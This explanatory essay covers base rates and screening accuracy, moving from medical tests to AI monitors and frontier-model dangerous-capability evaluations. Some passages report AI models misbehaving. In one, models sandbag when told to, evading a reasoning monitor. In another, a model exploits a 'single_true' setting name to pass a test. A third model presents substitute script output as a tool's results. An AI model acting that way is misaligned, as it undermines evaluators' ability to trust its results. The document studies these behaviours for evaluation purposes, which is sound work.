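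Patients' results show the same pattern. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,309 adults in Oxford with symptoms who had taken the same stool test for hidden blood twice. Ten had colorectal cancer. The first test was positive in nine of the ten and in 129 of the 1,299 people without cancer, so 6.5% of those who tested positive had cancer. The second test was positive again in eight of the nine and in 63 of the 129. If the errors had been independent, only about 11 of the 129 would have tested positive twice, and about 42% of people with two positives would have had cancer, rather than the actual 11%. The first positive multiplied the odds of cancer by about nine and the second by less than two. With only ten cancers, the figures for true cases are rough, but 63 repeated false positives are too many to be due to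 chance.

A test with a different name can have the same problem if it relies on the same evidence. According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, tests can reasonably be assumed independent only when they detect different biological signs, such as visible tissue damage and the microbe's genetic material. The two syphilis tests partly meet that condition because they detect different antibodies. Two AI classifiers trained on the same labelled examples may not meet it. If the labellers marked ordinary chemistry questions as dangerous, both classifiers would learn to flag them, even if their designs were very different.

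Comparing the two tests' results with each other cannot show whether they share errors. Dendukuri and Joseph describe a study in which researchers tested 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada for the parasite *Strongyloides*. A stool examination was positive for 40 people, a blood test for 125, and both for 38. Those counts fit a prevalence of 25% if the stool test is perfect, 77% if the blood test is perfect, or 100% if both tests miss many cases. Testing more people would not narrow these possibilities, because two tests give three independent counts and the calculation has at least five unknowns. Learning r requires establishing the true status of a sample of flagged items by other means.

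### Cases lost along the way

Requiring two positives also misses some true cases. If the two tests' errors are independent, the sensitivity of the whole screen is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Of 100 true cases, the first-pass test misses five and the confirmatory test rejects about five more.

A better confirmatory test could catch the second five missed cases, but catching the first five would take a more sensitive screen, because those cases never reach the confirmatory test. Even with a perfect confirmatory test, overall sensitivity would be limited to the screen's 95%. Fanshawe and colleagues make the general point that a sequence requiring both results to be positive can never be more sensitive than its less sensitive test.

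Designers can loosen the first-pass test to miss fewer cases. Suppose they raise its sensitivity to 99% and its specificity falls to 90%. With the independent, 99.9% specific confirmatory test, the screen finds 94 cases instead of 90. The final false alarms double from 50 to 100, so the PPV drops from 64% to 48%, and the confirmatory test handles about 100,000 items instead of 50,000. Whether finding four more cases justifies the extra false alarms and testing depends on how serious a missed case would be.

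Another option is to run both tests on everything and act if either is positive. This gives up the savings of a two-stage screen, and it helps only if the tests miss different cases. In the Oxford data, the second stool test would have added 48 false alarms and found no more cancers, because it also missed the one cancer that the first test missed.

### How few false alarms a rare condition allows

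Two limits follow from the formula, and neither depends on independence. For the first, call the share of all items still flagged after both tests the final flag rate. The true positives among them cannot outnumber the true cases in the whole population, so:

PPV ≤ base rate ÷ final flag rate

With the shared errors in the example, the screen finally flags about 5,090 items in a million, or 0.51%. Dividing the 0.01% base rate by 0.51% gives a ceiling of 2%, close to the actual 1.8%. A reviewer who has an estimate of the base rate can calculate this ceiling without knowing the sensitivity or specificity of either test. For example, OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so if a screen finally flagged 0.05% of messages for those signs, at most one in five of its flags could be correct. A low ceiling shows that a screen's positives are unreliable,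 but a screen with a high ceiling may also be unreliable, because the few items it flags may be the wrong ones.

The other limit follows from the share of positives that must be true. If one item in 10,000 is a true case, a million items contain 100 cases, and a screen with 90% overall sensitivity finds 90 of them. For 90% of its positives to be true, it can produce at most 10 false ones. The joint false positive rate, the share of non-cases that both tests flag, can therefore be no higher than about one in 100,000.

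| Target PPV | False alarms allowed per million | Share of the 49,995 first-pass false alarms that the confirmatory test may repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90 | 1 in 560 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 99% | about 1 | 1 in 55,000 |

The same limit applies to detecting computer intrusions. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records. Only two records in 100,000 would then be signs of an attack. With a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real if the detector caught every attack, and 58% if it caught only 70% of them. With a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every attack. Of the published detectors that Axelsson compared with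 the one-in-100,000 requirement, a few came close, while others had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

Researchers who score AI monitors also have to assume a base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict that a model is about to do something unethical, and it scores them as if 8% of cases were bad. It treats a monitor as informative if it misses no more than 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. None of the models it evaluated met both thresholds. A monitor that just met them would have a false positive rate of about 2.8%. If only one case in 10,000 were bad, about 0.3% of that monitor's flags would be correct. The 8% is itself a stand-in, since it comes from the rate of malicious requests by users, not the rate of misbehaviour by models.

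### How many trials it takes to show a low error rate

Test designers often report that a screen made no errors in a trial, but how much that proves depends on how many cases the trial included. If the true error rate is e, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when e is about 3/n, so after n cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave the rule for n above 30 and recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death.

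To show that a screen's joint false positive rate is below one in 100,000, its designers would have to run 300,000 known non-cases through it without one false positive. A screen whose true rate is exactly one in 100,000 would probably fail this trial, since it would produce about three false positives in 300,000 non-cases. Even if Burke and colleagues had found no false positives among the 135,187 applicants in the Army's HIV study, they could have shown only that the rate was below about one in 45,000.

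The designers have less work to do if the first-pass test's false positive rate is already well known. In the example that rate is 5%, so they need to show only that the confirmatory test repeats fewer than one in 5,000 of the first test's false alarms. They could do this by running the confirmatory test on 15,000 known false alarms and finding no repeats. These are also the right items to use, because errors shared by the two tests would show up among them.

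The rule also applies to missed cases. A screen that catches all of 30 known cases may still miss up to about 10% of true cases in the long run. When cases are rare, finding even 30 can be hard.

The trials have to be independent, so 300,000 rewordings of a few hundred questions count for much less than 300,000 separate questions. The test items also have to resemble those the screen will be used on. *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out that people use a released language model more often, and with more varied inputs, than its testers did, so behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur after release. If testers see no examples of some behaviour in 10,000 transcripts, the rule still allows up to 300 in a million similar uses, and it sets no limit for uses unlike the tests.

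The rule of three also applies to claims of perfect specificity. Vanderplas and Vanderplas, in *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors*, argued that rare events are a problem only for predictions from a single sign. Their example combined three variables to identify 70% of true cases and clear every non-case, at a base rate of 100 in 100,000. A combination can do better than one sign, but it would have to clear about 38,500 non-cases without a mistake for the rule to support a PPV of 90% at that base rate.

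Some statisticians think the rule of three is too cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several upper limits of this kind makes the result even more cautious, as would happen if designers multiplied the limits for each test to get one for the whole screen. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from everything already known about the likely error rate and updating it with the trial, on the grounds that conservative limits can backfire in later decisions. That suits a blood test with decades of results, but for a new AI classifier the starting estimate would be largely guesswork, and with no errors in the trial to correct it, the final estimate could depend mostly on that guess.

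### How reliable a positive needs to be

The right PPV depends on what happens after a positive. Let L be the loss that acting on a true case prevents, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting on a positive does more good than harm on average when PPV × L is greater than (1 − PPV) × C, which means:

PPV needed = C ÷ (C + L)

If acting on a false alarm does as much harm as missing a case, the PPV has to be above 50% to justify acting on a positive. If it does nine times as much harm, the PPV has to be above 90%.

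The case where misses and false alarms count equally matches an older standard for psychological tests. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, held that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. In the million-item example, calling everything harmless would produce 100 errors. The screen with the independent, 99% specific confirmatory test makes about 510 errors (10 missed cases and 500 false alarms), while the 99.9% specific version makes about 60. A screen makes fewer errors than calling everything harmless exactly when more than half its positives are true. Meehl and Rosen complained that reports on psychological tests almost never gave base rates, so readers could not tell which tests met this standard.

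Counting all errors equally would lead us to reject many useful screens. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) evaluates monitors for an AI system that drafts replies to customers, and assumes that a mistake reaching a customer costs $50 while having a senior employee check a correct draft costs $0.42. By the formula, checking flagged drafts is worthwhile if at least 0.8% of flags are correct. At those costs, acting on the first-pass test in the example would lose money, because its PPV is 0.19%. Adding the confirmatory test with shared errors would raise the PPV to 1.8% and save about $2,400 per million items before the cost of running that test, so it would be worth adding if each run cost less than about five cents.

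A false alarm can also disrupt good work. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examines monitors that insert a warning when a language model seems to have made a reasoning error. A correct warning may lead the model to fix the error, but a false one can derail a sound argument. The PPV above which warnings improved results overall varied considerably between models. When the model was told to rethink after a warning, more than 70% of a monitor's warnings could be false and it could still improve the results.

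A confirmatory test can do more harm than good when missing a true case is bad enough. Fanshawe and colleagues cite work by Hershey and others showing that adding a test can make a testing sequence worse, for some combinations of error rates and harms from errors. In the example, the independent, 99% specific confirmatory test removes about 49,500 false alarms and loses about five true cases. If missing a case were more than about 10,400 times as bad as acting on a false alarm, it would be better to act on every first-pass flag.

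The formula assumes that people respond to the thousandth alarm as carefully as to the first. Axelsson doubted this, citing studies of operators in power stations and steel mills that suggested most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. At the $0.42 price, checking pays even with 119 false alarms for every real one. But a reviewer who has learned to expect false alarms may dismiss the real one, in which case the check prevents no loss.

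## Choosing the first-pass flag for dangerous capabilities in a model

Whether an AI model has a dangerous capability depends partly on how its developer worded the threshold, so the wording matters before anyone chooses a test. Screening for syphilis is different because a patient either has the disease or does not, whatever the tests show.

### What counts as a case

OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning help beyond what they could have got from tools available in 2021. A model reaches the High level for cyber if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets.

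Two careful evaluators could apply these definitions to the same model and disagree. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the biological threshold is unclear because it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. It also calls the cyber threshold vague and warns that models could make human attackers far more effective before automating the attackers' work.

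Comparing models with the tools of 2021 affects how many count as High. If OpenAI compared each model with whatever was already on the market, one that only matched its rivals would add nothing new and so wouldn't count. Against the 2021 tools, every model as capable as the first High one is also High, so the number of High models keeps growing.

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capability if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capability if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of novel weapons. Anthropic (2026) revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026 to fit the threat it had in mind more closely. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older wording was about assisting expert-backed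 teams with moderate resources, and Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. But a model that substantially helped such a team without replacing anyone might have counted as a true case under the old wording and not under the new one, so the base rate could fall without any model changing.

No reference standard settles these disagreements. OpenAI makes its final decision by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and both companies sometimes apply safeguards because they cannot show that a model is below a threshold. Models rated High are therefore positives that a company acted on, and some may be false.

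### How common the cases are

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with each major release. The cards give these ratings for some of its models:

| Model | Release | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 2025 | High | Below High |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | High | High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High | High |
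| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, updated | August 2026 | High | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High | Critical |

OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same biology rating as ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that carries out tasks on a computer. It first rated a model High in cyber in February 2026. By August, the models rated High included the default model for free ChatGPT users, as OpenAI reported when it released that update.

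High capability in biology and cyber was therefore common among OpenAI's new models by mid-2026, but other capabilities were rare or absent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was below the Critical level in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. None of the GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement either. The share of recent OpenAI models above a threshold ranges from none to all, depending on the threshold.

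Anthropic's models show a similar split. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capability, and said the CB-2 decision was much less clear than for earlier models. It gave Claude Opus 5 the same two ratings and also placed it below the threshold for automating AI research. Claude Sonnet 5 belongs to a less capable class of models, and Anthropic judged that it would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons.

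Sonnet 5 fits the assumption that dangerous capabilities are rare among smaller models, but that assumption is weakening. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna High, the first time it had given that rating in any category to the smaller, faster members of a model family. The base rate is probably still low among the many small models that companies and hobbyists publish online, although few of these go through comparable testing.

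When cases are common, the main risk moves from false alarms to misses. Here is the first-pass test from the earlier million-item example, with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, at four base rates:

| Base rate | Chance that a flagged model is a case | Chance that an unflagged model is a case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 32% |

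In the last row, nearly every flagged model is dangerous, but so are almost a third of the models that pass as safe. A developer that studied only the flagged models further would be rechecking the results least likely to be wrong. Among the newest large models, those that test negative for High biology should now get a second test.

### Why a few related models are not a population

A developer's models are few and closely related, whereas infections among blood donors are mostly unrelated. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on attacking widely used, hardened software and found that it could not produce a working exploit of critical severity. OpenAI extended this finding to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and scored lower on cheaper tests. That inference is reasonable, but if the test of Sol missed an ability, all three ratings could be wrong for the same reason.

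The small numbers also make it hard to estimate a test's accuracy. If a test made no mistakes on ten unrelated models, its true error rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten models from three families would provide even less evidence, because some of them are related.

Models also improve from one generation to the next, whereas blood donors do not become steadily more likely to carry a disease. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so a base rate from past models would have been zero. A base rate of zero makes the positive predictive value zero, however strong the test result is. A better starting point is a forecast for the particular model, based on how close its predecessor came to that rating and how fast scores are rising. But the forecast depends partly on judgment, so the final probability will too.

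### Training compute as the first filter

The easiest flag to apply requires no test. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Engineers often estimate this total by multiplying the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then multiplying by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 9 × 10²³, less than a tenth of the threshold.

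A company whose model meets the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must then evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. The company can argue that its model is an exception and does not pose such risks, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The flag therefore has immediate consequences, unlike a reactive first test for syphilis, and the company must show that the flag is wrong. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

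California's frontier AI law sets a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit that law and the EU's code of practice, but kept its own Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

Compute is useful as a first filter because developers know it early, sometimes before training starts, and it does not depend on how well anyone questions the model. A model can do badly on a test by refusing to answer or by underperforming on purpose, but neither changes how much compute was used to train it. Compute is also a different kind of evidence from a test score, so the two are less likely to miss the same model for the same reason.

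Suppose that ten of 1,000 new models have a dangerous capability, and a compute threshold flags 30 models, including nine of the ten. The base rate for the next test rises from 1% to 30%, and nobody has to test the other 970. But the tenth dangerous model gets no further testing unless someone notices it in another way.

Critics expect such misses to become more common. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less training, and OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities without as much training. Models can also do better by using more computation when they answer, which a total of training computation leaves out. A small model can also learn from the output of a large one. The AI Act partly accounts for this last route, since its recitals include the computation used to generate synthetic training data. The Commission can also change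 the threshold, but only after it recognises the problem.

Another objection is that compute measures a model's general scale rather than its knowledge of biology or hacking. A specialised model trained on genetic data could be dangerous at a much smaller size. Regulators can respond by setting separate thresholds for such models. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reporting at 10²⁶ operations for most models but at 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

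Compute thresholds have the opposite problem among the largest models. If all of a developer's flagship models exceed the threshold, exceeding it cannot show which of them are dangerous. Compute thresholds are useful for deciding which models to test, but they provide little evidence about a model once it has been selected for testing.

### Automated tests and alert thresholds

Developers get their next flag from automated tests with preset warning scores, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. For High biology, OpenAI uses four sets of questions about laboratory work. OpenAI reported these results for Astra:

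| Test | Questions | Warning score | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people usually learn by doing the work or from colleagues, because it is seldom written down. OpenAI tests models for this knowledge because it suspects that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main things stopping novices from making a weapon.

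OpenAI has no fixed score at which its internal safety group must ask for the deeper studies, which the company calls "deep dives". This makes the screen hard for outsiders to evaluate, because the same results could lead to different next steps.

OpenAI first decides which models to test. Its framework covers new or updated releases with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. A small update, or a smaller model trained from a larger one, is included only if its abilities have grown unexpectedly, so someone has to notice that growth before the formal tests begin.

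Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. A model that passes an alert threshold may reach the full level within its next few versions, so the alert gives the company time to study the model more closely and strengthen safeguards. In 2025, Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its cyber alert threshold but had not reached the Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind (2025) describes following early-warning tests with a fuller analysis of the model's capabilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, the company also added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

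The right distance between an alert and the real threshold depends on how much models improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In a 2024 review of its compliance, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that it could not confidently predict margins with its methods. It relied instead on observed trends and rough predictions.

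### Where to set the cut-off

Three of OpenAI's four warning scores for High biology are the 80th-percentile score among experts who took the same test. On the virology questions, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and the 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31%. Only 12 scientists took the test on errors in unpublished methods, so its warning score depends heavily on about the third-best result. For the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI used the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

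Expert scores are a convenient reference point, but they don't measure the capability the threshold describes. A model could outscore most virologists on written questions and still be unable to guide a novice through weeks of practical work, or score below them and still give a novice the help they needed. The lines for the Critical level are even less certain. OpenAI used internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set them for its three new Critical biology tests, and acknowledged that setting each one was difficult.

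The rule for combining tests matters as much as the individual scores. After the adjustment for refusals, Astra was above the warning score on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High, but a rule that required all four would have cleared it. Flagging a model when any one test is positive misses fewer cases, which is usually better for a first pass, but it produces more false alarms as developers add tests.

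OpenAI says it aims for its evaluations to have high precision (positive predictive value) and high recall (sensitivity). Sensitivity matters more in a first pass, but false alarms are still disruptive. After the first flag on Astra in August, and before the expert assessments were complete, OpenAI paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet its new security requirements.

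With so few models, a developer could in principle skip the quick tests and study every model in depth. The main obstacle is lack of time. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial of biological risk, but found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Quick tests help a developer decide what to do in the meantime.

Outsiders can judge these choices only if developers explain them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM reporting criteria and urged developers to be more open where they still disclosed little.

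### When a test fails to bring out an ability

A capability threshold is about what a model could do for a determined user, which may be more than it does in a test. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and weak elicitation lowers a test's sensitivity. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Refusals are one cause. On the 60 questions about tacit knowledge, Astra's two scores correspond to about 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and six wrong answers. The raw score of 63% is well below the warning score of 80%, so without an adjustment the test would have cleared the model. Astra needed about ten more correct answers to reach 80%. It was right on 86% of the questions it answered, and at that rate it would have got about 14 of the refused ones right. Without refusals, it would therefore probably have scored above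 80%, unless the refused questions were also the hardest.

Counting every refusal as a success protects against misses but causes more false alarms. A model that refused every question would score 100%, even if it knew no biology. OpenAI attributes some of Astra's large score changes mostly to safety training, which made it refuse more often. Another method is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. OpenAI does this for its Critical biology tests, where refusals would otherwise hide much of what it wants to measure.

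The number of attempts matters too. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and an attacker can check its answers, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. A test that allows one attempt would record only the 20%. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers or having the model write out its reasoning first. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

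A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A warning threshold between those figures would have missed them. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor reading their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Since both models were following instructions, the experiment does not show that either would sandbag on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. If so, a low score from such a model is weak evidence that it is safe.

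### When every new model passes

A benchmark is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. If it is used to flag dangerous capability, a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose 99% of dangerous new models pass a test but 95% of harmless ones do too. If the chance that a model is dangerous was 50% before the test, a pass raises it only to 51%. A fail would lower it to 17%, so the test could still help rule out danger, but very few new models would fail it.

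Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results are not enough to show that the risk is high.

OpenAI suspects that two of the three biology tests on which Astra exceeded the warning score are saturated, and is considering retiring both. That would leave the virology test, on which Astra exceeded the warning score, and the test on published methods, on which it did not. OpenAI had found in the GPT-5.6 comparison that every model exceeded the warning score on the virology test and none reached it on the published methods test. Neither flag therefore distinguishes these models from one another, although both might be useful for comparing them with much weaker models.

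Raising the cut-off can help if the scores still differ. The highest virology score among the new GPT-5.6 models was 55.5%, which leaves plenty of room to raise the cut-off from 31%. Raising it does not help when scores are near the maximum, as happened with a set of 63 hacking puzzles. OpenAI chose them because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved them, but Sol scored 96.7% in July 2026. By September, OpenAI had retired that test and another cyber test as saturated.

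A perfect score can also come from memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to build attacks from known flaws in browser software. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given but used another published flaw from memory. OpenAI suspected that exposure to old flaws had inflated the result, and built a new version of the benchmark from 20 more recent flaws before the expert assessments that led to the Critical rating.

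Replacement tests can also have faults. In one of the biology tests that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to identify which of five proteins bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some versions of the model worked out that only one did because the name of a setting in the test software included "single_true". A model could score better that way without knowing any more biology, and OpenAI found the problem only by reading transcripts.

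When a first-pass test can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, a developer can give every new frontier model the more thorough assessment. Anthropic took this approach to sabotage risk. It found that showing a model had not crossed its AI research threshold was becoming harder and more subjective, so it committed to writing a detailed sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

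Anthropic's decisions on novel weapons have moved in the same direction. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind the company's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of the CB-2 threshold, and found that most of it came from people working with the model and judging its ideas and advice. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for that threshold dated from May 2026. A quick first-pass flag therefore had little role, and the decision depended mainly on slower tests that people have to run.

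## Confirming that a flagged model has the dangerous capability

A flag from a written test doesn't show whether people could do more harm with the model's help, or whether the model could break into a defended network on its own. Evaluators have three main ways to find out: have experts question the model for hours, run an uplift trial that compares people working with and without the model, or let the model attempt a complete attack on a simulated network. These tests usually take more work than a benchmark, and they add the most evidence when their errors have different causes from those of the benchmark that raised the flag.

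### Questioning by experts

In red-teaming, people try to get harmful help out of a model and judge how useful it would be. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the model. They asked it to retrieve protocols, troubleshoot experiments and use biological design software, then rated its average success in a survey at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It performed like a specialist on knowledge questions but did worse at operating software.

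The exercise took at most 35 hours of the experts' time, so a developer can repeat it for each major release. Experts can also notice things that a fixed set of questions would miss. For example, evaluators from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, asked the same model to use a protein design tool. The model couldn't get the tool to run, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. A grader who saw only the output might have given the model credit.

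But expert questioning, like a written benchmark, may not show how much the model would help a novice. An expert knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, while a novice may not be able to do either. Some of SecureBio's checks also reused benchmark questions. It gave the model 15 virology questions that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, usually got wrong, and ten control questions. Much like o3, the model failed the hard questions and answered the controls. Because the questions came from the benchmark, that result cannot show whether the benchmark measures the right ability.

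To decide whether a model meets an uplift threshold, experts also have to predict how much it would help other people. OpenAI's seven experts thought the model could help graduate students considerably. They expected a lack of laboratory skill to hold back inexperienced users, and thought the model's mistakes could cause even a semi-experienced person to lose months of work.

Predictions like these can be badly wrong. In a survey linked to a large laboratory trial, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 27% of novices with AI models and 12% of those without to complete the central tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported actual rates of 5.2% with AI models and 6.6% without. If experts overestimate uplift because they are impressed by the same written answers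 that earn high benchmark scores, their agreement with a benchmark adds little evidence that a model has the dangerous capability.

### Uplift trials with written tasks

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people, rather than relying on experts' estimates. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people with ordinary tools such as web search, people who also have the model, and the model alone. It defines uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means the model added nothing. If nobody can do the task without the model but some people can with it, the ratio is infinite, and the paper recommends the closest scrutiny for that model.

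Developers' own trials have mostly used planning tasks, because graders can score a plan without anyone handling a pathogen. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic later found larger effects among specialists. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, specialists with the model did 1.97 times as well on a virus reconstruction task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial with 33 biologists, the average score was 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without one, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

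In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked either only with them or only without them. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate because they compare the odds of a correct answer.

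This result confirms less than it seems to, because the participants were answering benchmark questions. On a virology test of the kind used to flag models, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. A novice could reach 28% by copying the model's answers, and the models often did better alone. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. If the questions don't predict performance in the laboratory well, the trial will have the same error as the benchmark.

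The results of one task also suggest that much of the AI's help was in finding information. On a long virology problem where all participants received the key research paper at the start, those with AI scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study closer to the real task. Non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. But participants still only had to write the protocol, not carry it out.

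### The laboratory trial

Earlier hands-on trials were short or had no more than about ten participants. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger one in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet without AI tools. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off.

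The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site gave them goals, equipment and a list of supplies, but no protocols. The virus was a type that researchers use to carry genes into cells, and it is not known to cause disease. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

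The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The table compares the results with those from the written tasks.

| Study and outcome | Without AI | With AI | Effect, with 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues: correct answers | About 5% | About 17% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues: all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
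| Hong and colleagues: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | Risk ratio 1.25 (about 0.97 to 1.60) |
| Hong and colleagues: a typical task, estimated from all five | | | Risk ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

A risk ratio compares success rates, so 0.79 means the group with AI completed the core tasks slightly less often. The last row comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues chose after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome, which they fixed in advance.

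AI did seem to help people get started. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average than those without it, and more of them reached each of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, except the last step of DNA assembly.

The laboratory trial therefore did not confirm that models with high scores on written biology tests have the dangerous capability. Participants could use o3, which had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation. If the benchmark had been a good guide to what novices could achieve with the model, the group with AI should have done much better than the group without it.

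### Why the trial found no clear effect

The simplest explanation is that the models could not help much. Another is that the trial was too small to detect the help they gave. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

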